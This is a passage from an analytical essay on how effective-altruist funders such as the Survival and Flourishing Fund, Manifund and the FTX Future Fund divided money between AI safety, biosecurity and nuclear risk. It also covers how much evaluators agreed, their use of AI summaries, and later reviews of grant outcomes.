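| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.9M | $2.6M | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.29M | $0.16M | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $1.3M | $2.9M | $2.1M | 6% |

"Everything else" includes fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. Ovelle Bio belongs here despite its name, because it works on fertility.

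The low figure for biosecurity equals the sum of two recommendations published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund: $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio. Adding the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($565,000), which advises on both AI and biosecurity, and Panoplia Laboratories ($60,000) gives a total that matches the high figure. SecureBio also receives SecureDNA's money on its behalf, so most of the round's biosecurity funding passes through one charity.

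The grant closest to nuclear risk went to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a catastrophe such as a nuclear war ruins harvests. The evaluators recommended $30,000, less than the $40,000 a speculator had already advanced.

The six evaluators in the Main Track supplied $2.18 million of the $2.25 million for SecureDNA and SecureBio. The simulated evaluator, which averages everyone's curves, gave nothing to either of them, or to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Panoplia or ALLFED. The simulation counts what the human evaluators have already given, so its zeros don't mean that the average evaluator thought these groups worthless. But they suggest that biosecurity's 7 percent depended on a few enthusiasts, and that a process based only on averages might have given it less.

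The median recommendation in the round was about $240,000. The three largest were for the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, and together they made up 15 percent of the total. SecureDNA's was the fourth largest.

### Manifund's 146 grants

Manifund lists every grant in its 2025 cycle but doesn't sort them by risk. In the table below, a grant counts as AI if its title or description is about AI, or if the recipient works mainly on AI safety. This rule is broad enough to include a tool for detecting AI-written text and research on how AI systems should treat animals.

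| Category | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 114 | $1.64M | 83% |
| Doubtful | 10 | $0.25M | 13% |
| Neither AI nor another catastrophic risk | 22 | $0.09M | 4% |

Four projects account for all the money that is hard to classify by cause. Lightcone ($135,000) runs a general discussion forum and a conference venue as well as the AI Alignment Forum. The titles "Philanthropic advising" ($50,000) and "General Career Support" ($38,000) don't identify a cause. The fourth project ($29,000) tries to isolate the information in language models about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers work on AI systems, but they want to reduce the risk that someone will use such a system to build a weapon. If this project counts as biosecurity, biosecurity's share rises from zero to 1.5 percent. If all four projects count as AI, AI's share is 96 percent.

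The other 22 grants averaged about $4,000 and paid for things like a YouTube channel about progress, a project to improve eligibility for organ donation, and a campaign against killing male chicks.

The median grant in the cycle was about $6,500. Grants under $10,000 made up 56 percent of all grants but only 13 percent of the money, while the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43 percent of the money. Forethought, Lyptus Research and Lightcone together received $650,000, which was a third of the total and more than twice the share that went to the top three recipients at SFF.

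Of the 25 projects with more than one regrantor, twelve had two, seven had three, five had four and Forethought had five. Ryan Kidd or Austin Chen took part in 23 of them. Both made many small grants, often of a few thousand dollars, and these explain most of the overlap in the number of projects but not the overlap in dollars. Without the two of them, only ten projects would have had more than one regrantor, but those ten still received about half of the money that the other regrantors gave.

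### One donor, three ways of choosing

The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 report breaks down spending by area for its regrantors, its open call and its staff. All three spent the same donor's money within about four months, so their allocations can be compared in a way that today's platforms don't allow. The report's biosecurity category also includes recovery from catastrophes.

| Route | Total | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share |
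|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | $31M | $11M | $1M | 3% |
| Open call | $27M | $5M | $12M | 44% |
| Staff | $73M | $5M | $18M | 25% |
| All grants | $132M | $20M | $30M | 23% |

Regrantors gave about eleven times as much to AI as to biosecurity, while biosecurity got more than AI through the other two routes. The fund rounded its figures to the nearest million, so the regrantors' share could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent, but rounding can't explain a gap this large.

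Regrantors also gave $7 million to the effective altruism movement and $5 million to economic growth. They gave less than $1 million to the category for relations between great powers, which might include work on nuclear war. The fund's staff separately gave Longview Philanthropy money to regrant, partly in nuclear weapons policy, so at least some of the nuclear funding also went through specialists.

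The comparison is limited because the staff's biosecurity total comes from only three grants, so one large decision could have changed it a lot. Regrantors may also have left biosecurity to the staff. Still, if the donor's priorities had determined the split, the three routes should have divided their money more similarly.

### Why the delegated money favours AI

Tallinn's focus on the risk of extinction from AI explains much of how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its money. According to Shapira, Tallinn wants to fund restrictions such as limits on training runs and global off switches, as well as technical work to make AI safer if it can't be stopped. SFF described both of its specialised tracks for 2026 in terms of AI. It intended that year's three theme rounds partly for work that earlier rounds had neglected, but none of them is about biosecurity or nuclear weapons.

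Manifund's donors leave the choice of projects to regrantors, so whom Manifund picks matters more there. Chen made 14 of the 22 grants outside AI. Together, he, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch gave all but about $1,000 of the $88,000. Neel Nanda, Joel Becker, Marius Hobbhahn and Ethan Perez, who all work at AI companies or organisations that evaluate AI, made none of the 22. In 2023 Kleinwaks, Manifund's one biosecurity specialist, spent most of her budget on a pandemic project. Her grant fits the same pattern, though one specialist doesn't prove much.

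SFF's evaluators may have a similar effect. Most of the nine it named in 2025 are known for their work on AI. Another three remained anonymous and could have included a biosecurity specialist.

Another possible explanation is that biosecurity projects need laboratories and cost too much for a regrantor. Biosecurity grants in the Future Fund's open call averaged about $750,000, compared with $330,000 for AI. A regrantor with $100,000 can't do much for a $750,000 project. But Kleinwaks's grant and SFF's $60,000 for Panoplia show that there are smaller projects to fund. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also spent $1.39 million on estimates of how likely biological threats are, and some of it went to individuals for independent research, which needs no laboratory.

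The need for secrecy better explains biosecurity's small share of funding at Manifund than at SFF. Manifund publishes proposals, which will deter some biosecurity applicants. SFF doesn't publish them and asks applicants how widely it may share their materials, yet it gave biosecurity only 7 percent of its funding.

The last explanation, that larger funders already cover biosecurity, is partly true. But Coefficient also gives hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety, and the platforms still fund AI. The explanation works only if larger funders cover good biosecurity projects better than good AI projects.

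### Biosecurity and nuclear money from other funders

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, more than SFF gave to all of biosecurity in 2025. It also gave $450,000 to Brown University's Pandemic Center and $264,000 to the MIT Media Lab. These grants don't add up to an annual total. SFF has also funded SecureBio, which makes SecureBio less dependent on one funder but does little for groups that Coefficient overlooks.

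Smaller public funds used to cover several risks at once. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund granted more than $3.5 million after August 2022 for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to its report for 2024, the fund granted about $1.3 million that year, including $733,000 to six European groups working on the EU's AI law. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $150,000 for both biosecurity and AI. The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 to promote deterrence without nuclear weapons, and the Pacific Forum received $50,000 for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

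By 2025 all six of the fund's grants seem to have involved AI. Longview Philanthropy described work on AI policy, AI and arms control, the abilities of AI systems, and their potential to speed up biological misuse. Longview is now closing the fund because running it well takes time it would rather spend advising major donors. Those donors can still use its private Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Longview began 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, a much more even split than on any of the delegating platforms.

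Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money, runs the clearest alternative for small donors. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, worth $1.68 million in total. By subject, they divide like this:

| Main subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | $690,000 |
| AI | 4 | $540,000 |
| AI and biosecurity | 2 | $350,000 |
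| AI in arms control | 1 | $100,000 |

The largest grant, $400,000, pays for research on how to end a nuclear war. The fund's staff developed the proposal with the researcher Jeffrey Lewis after deciding that too few people were planning for what happens if deterrence fails. Another $250,000 launched a dialogue between American, Chinese and Russian experts. Research and meetings like these are cheap enough for a few regrantors to fund together, if they know the people who do the work.

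Founders Pledge, Longview, Carnegie and PAX sapiens set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers because most promising nuclear projects cost more than any one of them could provide. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. The average award, about $450,000, was 2.7 times the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund's average grant in 2025.

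The two Founders Pledge grants that mention biosecurity most prominently are also about AI. Other funders also combine the two fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, requested biosecurity proposals for its AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a California Institute of Technology project to detect dangerous proteins that mimic natural ones. Someone tallying grants by recipient could count that one as AI, biosecurity or both. Some of the apparent shift from biosecurity to AI therefore comes from how grants are labelled, though disease surveillance and protective equipment remain useful whether or not an attacker had help from AI.

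### Is the concentration a mistake?

Supporters of concentrating the money on AI can argue that it is both more dangerous and more urgent than other risks. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent and gave even odds of human-level general AI by 2033. If they are right about the date, a dollar spent on AI safety now may be worth far more than one spent in ten years, while nuclear war has no similar deadline. But the survey's risk figure covers all causes, not just AI, and many of the respondents have built their careers on the view that AI matters most.

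Founders Pledge offers more independent evidence that AI has urgent funding opportunities, because its fund covers every catastrophic risk and has no duty to favour AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, roughly twice what the fund gave to purely AI projects in all of 2025. Two of the grants, totalling $700,000, were for testing whether AI systems manipulate people, because the EU's regulator was about to gain enforcement powers but lacked the capacity to do all the testing itself.

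There is also a case for letting regrantors specialise. A regrantor who works on AI evaluations can tell a good evaluation project from a bad one but may not know which vaccine laboratory deserves money. Telling that person to diversify would waste the expertise the donor hoped to gain by delegating. The fund at Founders Pledge still had $7.5 million available in December 2025, much of it from donations late in the year, so a shortage of money was not limiting its biosecurity and nuclear grants at the time.

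The concentration on AI is a blind spot if some neglected projects elsewhere are better than the weakest AI projects the platforms fund, even if AI is as important as its supporters think. The Future Fund's figures make this plausible. Its open call found $12 million of biosecurity projects that its staff wanted to support, while more than 100 regrantors found about $1 million. Regrantors can't compare an AI project with a biosecurity project they have never heard of, so their grants are weak evidence of which is better.

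Acceptance rates are weaker evidence. The nuclear consortium funded about 2.4 percent of applications, while Astral Codex Ten funded 6.4 percent (42 of 654) in 2025, but the nuclear applications may have been worse or larger.

SFF could have doubled its biosecurity funding in 2025 without increasing the round by cutting its AI grants by only about 9 percent, which would still have left AI with 78 percent of the money. SFF also knows how to find suitable evaluators, since it promised specialists for each of its 2026 theme rounds. One of these, the climate round, has a budget of $2 million to $4 million, about what biosecurity received in the 2025 round. A biosecurity round of that size would let specialists judge whether the platforms have been missing good projects.

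## How far evaluators agree

Specialists might also disagree about which biosecurity projects deserve money. When evaluators disagree, an applicant's chances depend partly on who reads the application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns returning applicants that a new round will probably have different evaluators with different opinions.

Agreement would be reassuring, but it doesn't prove that evaluators are right, since they may all have believed the same misleading pitch. A simple model separates agreement from accuracy. Let each evaluator's estimate of a project be the sum of its true value, an error that all the evaluators share, and an error of that evaluator's own. If these three vary independently from project to project, with variances T, S and I, then

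correlation between two evaluators = (T + S) / (T + S + I)

correlation between one evaluator and the truth = √(T / (T + S + I)).

A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The table compares two panels of six evaluators, both with T = 1. The first has no shared error (S = 0, I = 3), and the second has a lot (S = 2, I = 1).

| | Mostly individual errors | Mostly shared errors |
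|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two evaluators | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of one evaluator with the truth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of the panel's average with the truth | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The members of both panels are equally good judges individually, but the panel that disagrees more is far more accurate on average, because averaging partly cancels individual errors but not shared ones. SFF gets only some of this benefit because it averages evaluators' views for only about a tenth of the money.

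### Three tracks with the same applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round allows an unusual comparison, because evaluators in the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks could all fund the same applications. These are some of the amounts SFF published. The last column is for the simulated evaluator.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
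| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

Excluding the simulated evaluator, 33 of the 88 recipients (38 percent) got money from only one track. Nineteen of these got it from the Freedom Track, eleven from the Main Track and three from the Fairness Track. Only nine recipients got money from all three. The Fairness Track differed most from the others, partly because it had so little money. The Main Track gave nothing to seven of the Fairness Track's eight favourites.

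The Main and Freedom tracks spent similar totals, so they are easier to compare. Both funded the same 46 projects, but often in very different amounts. For 15 of the 46, the two amounts were within a factor of two of each other. For 16, one track gave at least ten times as much as the other. Adding up the smaller of the two amounts for every project gives $4.5 million, a little under a third of what each track spent. The AI Policy Institute and Palisade were the only two recipients in both tracks' top ten by amount. Two random selections of ten from 120 applications would have about one in common on average.

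Across all 88 recipients, the rank correlation between the amounts given by the two tracks is –0.05. By that measure, knowing what one track gave a project would not help predict what the other gave.

### Why the table exaggerates the disagreement

The table includes only projects that somebody funded, so if one track gave a project nothing, another must have given it something. This alone pushes the correlation down. SFF's organiser, replying to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by an evaluator from 2026, said the 2025 round had about 120 proposals. Roughly 30 proposals that got nothing are therefore missing from the table. Counting them as zeros for both tracks raises the correlation to about 0.3, which is still low. This figure is fairer because agreeing on what to reject is also agreement.

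The amounts are also allocations rather than scores. Each dollar from one track lowers a project's value to the others, so in an extreme case perfect agreement can look like complete disagreement. Suppose two evaluators, Gita and Hugo, both think project A is slightly better than project B, and that each $1,000 a project receives lowers its value by a bit more than that difference. Gita goes first and gives A $1,000, which leaves it just below B. Hugo therefore gives $1,000 to B, which leaves B just below A, and so on. After 100 turns each, Gita has given $100,000 to A and nothing to B, while Hugo has done the reverse.

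Something like this may have happened to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Main Track gave it nothing and the Freedom Track almost nothing, yet the simulated evaluator gave it $431,000. The simulation averages the curves of twelve people, only three of whom were in the Fairness Track. Either those three rated the Centre extremely highly, or some of the other nine also liked it but wanted to fund other things first.

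Conflicts of interest may explain the most extreme case in the table, MIRI. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the Main Track's six evaluators. In 2021 SFF's evaluators could not fund an organisation with which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, at most four of the six could have given MIRI anything, so the $46,000 is poor evidence of what the track's evaluators thought of it. Lightcone's small sum from the Freedom Track could have a similar cause, since Zvi, one of that track's three evaluators, had to recuse himself from Lightcone's application in 2021. No such conflict is apparent for SecureDNA.

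The tracks also had different aims, though this probably matters less than it sounds. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) describes asking at the first meeting of that year's Freedom Track how much weight to put on freedom. He was told to give it some weight, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case on the basis of freedom, so he moved those that did up his list, but still looked at every application and gave money to whatever seemed best.

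Zvi also deliberately differed from other evaluators. He marked down projects that recruit and train researchers, partly because he expected others to rank them highly, and he favoured groups that would struggle to raise money elsewhere. He thought METR did great work but preferred to save his money, because its budget was outgrowing SFF's and everyone already knew it was good. An evaluator who agreed with him about the merits of every project, but didn't consider other donors in this way, would have made quite different grants.

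Evaluators can publicly disown a recommendation, and in 2025 they did so for only two of the 88, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology. Some may have kept other objections private, but a typical zero probably means the evaluator saw better uses for the money, not that they thought the project was bad.

All of this is less certain because there were so few evaluators. The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for the six in the Main Track, so one enthusiastic evaluator could account for most of a seven-figure grant. Differences between the tracks may therefore reflect the views of just two people.

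Comparing evaluators' first curves would be a better way to measure agreement, and it wouldn't require a new experiment. SFF lets evaluators publish their first and final curves, as long as they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. The first curves would show what evaluators thought of applicants before the main discussions, whether or not they ended up funding them. If most evaluators in a round shared theirs, privately if necessary, someone could calculate how often they independently agreed.

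### Reviewers of scientific grants

Scientific funders have studied this more carefully. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, an experiment imitating review at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They asked 43 researchers to review 25 real applications for cancer research. Several reviewers scored each application separately and listed its strengths and weaknesses.

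Pier and colleagues found essentially no agreement among reviewers. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. Individual reviewers fairly consistently gave worse scores to applications in which they found more weaknesses, but they differed on how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

The experiment has the same problem as SFF's table because it included only projects that eventually won funding. Nine of the 25 did so only after the applicants revised their proposals. Reviewers might have agreed easily about clearly inadequate applications. The study does show that experts using common criteria can fail to agree on how to rank good applications, and most difficult funding decisions are between good applications. SFF's evaluators have no common scoring scale and read applications on many more subjects, so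 a correlation of 0.3 does not reflect especially badly on them.

A 2017 paper from the same research group, *Your comments are meaner than your score*, found that after discussion, the members of a panel agreed more with one another, but separate panels agreed less. SFF's tracks have also met separately. In 2024 Zvi could compare notes with only the two other people in the Freedom Track, which he thought made it hard to divide up the work. Discussion could have increased agreement within each track while reducing agreement between tracks. Agreement among evaluators is therefore more informative to an applicant if it existed before they met.

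### What evaluators do with their time

The 2026 evaluator who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* doesn't think they read a single application in full. One task was to spend an hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator found this impossible.

SFF's organiser replied that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided the more detailed investigations among themselves. That task is more reasonable, but still rushed. In 2024 the meetings alone took nine to twelve hours. If they took as long in 2026 and counted towards the official 30 hours, evaluators had 18 to 21 hours left. That is less than half an hour for each of the 50 applications, without allowing any time for skimming.

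Most evaluators seem to work longer than they have to. They have an incentive to, because donors set each evaluator's budget at the end of the round, and those who have done more work tend to get more influence. Even so, Zvi read most applications only once in 2024. If a project looked very unlikely to meet his bar, he gave it a rough rating and moved on. For more promising projects, he contacted people who knew the applicants and sometimes called the applicants, usually for 30 to 60 minutes.

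Zvi was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could check himself, or someone he trusted who was working on the project or vouching for it. This is a sensible way to save time, but he admits that it favours people who already have the right connections, and he doubts that he corrected for this enough. It can also create the shared errors in the model above if several evaluators trust the same friend.

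Scott Alexander has the same difficulty with unfamiliar projects. In 2025 he turned down some good ideas for Astral Codex Ten grants because he and his helpers couldn't investigate them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

Applicants adapt to the evaluators too. After his first round, in 2021, Zvi wrote publicly that the S-process rewarded organisations for asking for a lot of money and for telling a tidy story that linked them to credible people. In 2024 he received many applications that did this, some asking for far more than the organisation had ever spent. He went back over his ratings to reward modest requests, and says that aggressive ones backfired with at least one other evaluator.

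By 2024 SFF had also improved its software. In 2021 evaluators had described each project with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and how sharply the value curve bent between them. A large request stretched the whole curve, which made it easier to give an organisation even a small grant. The improved software let evaluators draw the curve in straight segments, so they could put a high value on the first $100,000 and almost none on the rest. Zvi guessed that asking for more still helped applicants slightly.

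Some apparent disagreement comes from evaluators entering values they don't mean. The critical post describes an experienced evaluator whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, which implied that no applicant could make good use of more. After the author objected, the evaluator changed some of the curves. Another 2026 evaluator, who endorsed the post, thought the example might be about them and said the original numbers had made more sense in context. The author also suspects that several evaluators left the matching-pledge settings at their defaults because they didn't understand them.

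New evaluators are especially prone to such mistakes, and the author says most of the evaluators were new and had little training. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. SFF changes the panel every year, which brings in independent opinions. These appear valuable in the model, but each new panel has to relearn what the last one knew.

The author still thought SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better process could have with the same money. Zvi accepted the specific criticisms and remained positive about the fund overall.

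### What AI does for evaluators

Evaluators often relied on AI summaries in 2026 because the applications were so long. SFF's organisers say they introduced AI in between five and ten ways that year. In one, an AI system compares an evaluator's notes with a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful, and suggests improvements. Some evaluators apparently mistook the checklist for a compulsory scoring rubric. The critical post complained about confusing AI-generated names for applications, but SFF's organiser replied that people had assigned the names by hand.

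In 2024 Zvi wrote that Claude helped, but only to a limited extent. Two years later he said that better tools, including AI, helped a lot, and that changes SFF made during the round were already producing large gains. He thought many easy improvements remained. His account is encouraging about speed, but it doesn't show whether the grants were better.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a generous budget for language models and a set of tools for examining applications. Habryka disliked SFF's checklist and planned to rebuild the tools from scratch. In *Lightcone Commons* he lets evaluators choose how they work with AI. This might improve the panel's overall quality as well as being more pleasant for its members. If twelve people read the same AI summary and it omits a project's main weakness, all twelve make the same mistake. They will then agree more, and anyone who takes agreement as a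 sign of quality will think the process has improved. People who ask their own questions are less likely to all miss the same thing, although they may be using the same model.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that AI-assisted proposals are arriving faster than people can review them. To test whether language models could do some of the reviewing, they made controlled changes to proposals submitted to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, and checked which problems the models detected. Performance varied a great deal, and the models missed most of the flaws in clarity.

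That weakness is a problem for a fund that relies on summaries. A model can turn a muddled plan into a clear paragraph, removing what may have been the best evidence that the applicant hadn't thought the plan through.

*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* compares language models' ratings of research papers with detailed ratings by human experts. Rating papers is easier in one way than rating grant proposals, because a paper already contains its results, while a funder has to guess whether the work will succeed. People and models also predict what tier of journal will publish each paper, so the organisers can check both against the actual outcome. They plan trials in which people and AI systems evaluate research together, which would be closer to how SFF and Lightcone Commons use AI.

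Neither platform appears to have published a test of whether AI improves its own evaluators' judgement. SFF could run one fairly cheaply. It could take 40 applications and randomly give each evaluator the AI summary for half of them and the full text for the other half, with the same time allowed for both. A few people could then investigate all 40, spending several hours on each. If the ratings based on summaries were as close to these careful ratings as the ratings based on the full text, evaluators would have more reason to rely on summaries. At four hours per application, each careful reader would need 160 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $16,000 per reader, less than most of the speculation grants in the 2025 table.

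## How the grants turned out

Few funders in this field have checked what their grants achieved. Four of the five reviews described below come from the organisation that made the grants. The reviews also use different measures of success, such as a grantee's own rating of the first year or a much larger grant three years later.

### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The oldest review, and the only one from outside, is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere looked up the recipients of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He quickly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, followed up with some of them, and rated the results against expectations. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

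| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40 percent and found it disappointing, although he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The figures in his table are slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, went at least as well as expected, and they received about 41 percent of the money.

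Sempere could learn little about six of the grants, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48 percent, if all six failed, to 74 percent, if they all succeeded. He at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up, he found that some of the quiet grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming a similar grant every year, and rated the result better than expected. He added that the views matter mainly if they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

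The other was a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated the outcome as expected. But he thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier, so it was still unclear whether Kocherga was worth funding.

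Sempere kept the other assessments private because most grantees had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken public verdict could hurt them. That seems fair to the grantees, but donors can't see which kinds of grant did well. He reported that people who had already done similar work were much more successful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done such a review before. The fund went on to make about 800 more grants, so his sample is a small part of its history.

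### What happened to Scott Alexander's grantees

Alexander has followed up on the first two rounds of ACX Grants, from late 2021 and early 2024, which cost about $3 million in total. A year after the first round, he asked grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022) gives an average of 6.5. Of the 33 ratings it published, 24 were above 5 and five were below. Alexander wasn't sure whether applicants had been too modest about their chances, were now inflating their progress, or had really done better than expected.

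Some of the early self-ratings were poor predictions. A team writing software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10. It made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to American and European regulators, but switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out. The team had also received money from the FTX Future Fund, so this switch is one of the few visible results of that fund's grants. Another team gave itself 5 because its plan for tutoring software probably wouldn't work, but it later started a venture-backed company.

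Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) has 73 entries, and at least 17 of them contain no new report from the grantee. Many of Alexander's emails had gone to spam folders, and some of the silent grantees were clearly active. He could find nothing about two others. Two grantees had returned the money. Alexander also hadn't noticed that a project he had funded to repeat new psychology experiments had been running for years and had completed eleven replications.

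Even when Alexander knew what had happened, he often found it hard to say whether a grant had succeeded. He had supported a campaign for approval voting in Seattle's primaries, but the city council put a rival system, instant-runoff voting, on the same ballot, and voters narrowly chose that. His grantees had campaigned against instant-runoff voting, but Alexander wondered whether the result still counted as a success because Seattle had adopted a new voting method, and he included it in his list of grantees' achievements.

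A training course for health workers in Nigeria was easier to assess. More than 11,000 people completed it, and an evaluation found that birth attendants provided better care afterwards. The charity's model estimates that the course is 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. None of the grants for work on catastrophic risks has a comparable figure. The closest result comes from a study of far-UVC lamps, which showed that ordinary filters can remove the ozone the lamps produce. This solves a practical problem with using the lamps to defend against pandemics, but few people use them yet.

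Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying groups, particularly Good Ancestors in Australia, which began with an exploratory grant to a lobbyist who often commented on his blog. Good Ancestors was later the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry on AI, and Alexander credits it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He thinks this alone justifies a substantial part of what he spent on all his grants. But he is wary of his own enthusiasm, because lobbyists are good at sounding successful. Other grantmakers had also told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better ones.

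He was disappointed that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Applicants who wrote well and replied quickly also tended to succeed, and his doubts about how a clever idea would produce results were nearly always right. These findings don't fit well with the hope that a small funder will do best by backing people nobody else has noticed. Manifold, which received $20,000 and became one of his biggest successes, is the main exception.

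Alexander also tried to put a price on the whole programme, as a sanity check rather than a real estimate. He valued the companies that came out of it at about $50 million and assumed that an early investor would have received 5 percent, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies. If the grants to charities had done equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million, but whether they had is what a review of the grants was supposed to find out. The company figure is also shaky, because $22 million of it came from an old valuation of Manifold, which had since struggled to find revenue.

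In 2022 he had suggested a different measure. Several of his grantees had later received much bigger grants from the Future Fund, and he thought this might be the programme's most important result, because those grants came to more money than his own.

### The successes Manifund chose

Manifund has reviewed its own regranting twice. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) described three favourite regrants and some that suited the programme less. Richardson had only recently joined Manifund and called the opinions "low-confidence hot takes". Richardson considered a regrant good if it went to an early project that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, or that a regrantor knew unusually well. These criteria mostly concern the decision to fund a project, so a grant can meet them even if the project achieves little.

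One of the favourite grants paid for the 2024 edition of Gavin Leech's overview of AI safety research. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000, enough for a basic version. Open Philanthropy learned of the proposal through a Manifund post and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The overview came out, but it received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have approved the grant knowing this. Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant.

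In 2026 Manifund published a list of its best early regrants. It had asked Claude to rank the regrants in hindsight, and it listed the top five and the eighth. Manifund told donors that a few successes could prove the programme's value, because in hits-based giving a few grants produce most of the benefit.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed, according to Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
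| Robert Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Research tools used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | A standard test of whether AI models have lost hazardous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Five full-time staff and early reporting on DeepSeek |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Tests for scheming, and about 40 staff |

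The six grants total about $741,000, or 15 percent of the $5.1 million that regrantors had given by July 2026. That comparison is a little unfair to Manifund, because much of the money is too recent to judge. The six also equal about two fifths of the $1.8 million that Manifund budgeted for regrantors in 2023, when regrantors made most of these grants. If the projects have done as well as Manifund thinks, the first year was good even if all the other grants failed.

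The grant to Long is the best example of a regrantor seeing an opportunity that an application process would have missed. Long was one of the leading experts on AI consciousness, but he wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker thought this was preposterous and paid for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading model, Claude Opus 4. A donor who cares only about human extinction may not value this work much.

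The $190,000 from Dan Hendrycks had a more direct result. A PhD student and an undergraduate used it to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to check whether they have removed dangerous information from a model. That use shows that other people found the work useful, so there is no need to infer it from later donations. It is still unknown how much the benchmark has reduced the chance of an attack.

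Judged by later funding, the regrants to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, would have looked like failures in an early review and successes in one a few years later. Before the regrants, ChinaTalk had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year. Becker explained at the time that donors avoided work on China, partly for political reasons and partly because they knew little about it. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, one of ChinaTalk's backers wrote that most of the projects they had funded later received significant money from others, with ChinaTalk as the notable exception. It has since received grants from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving.

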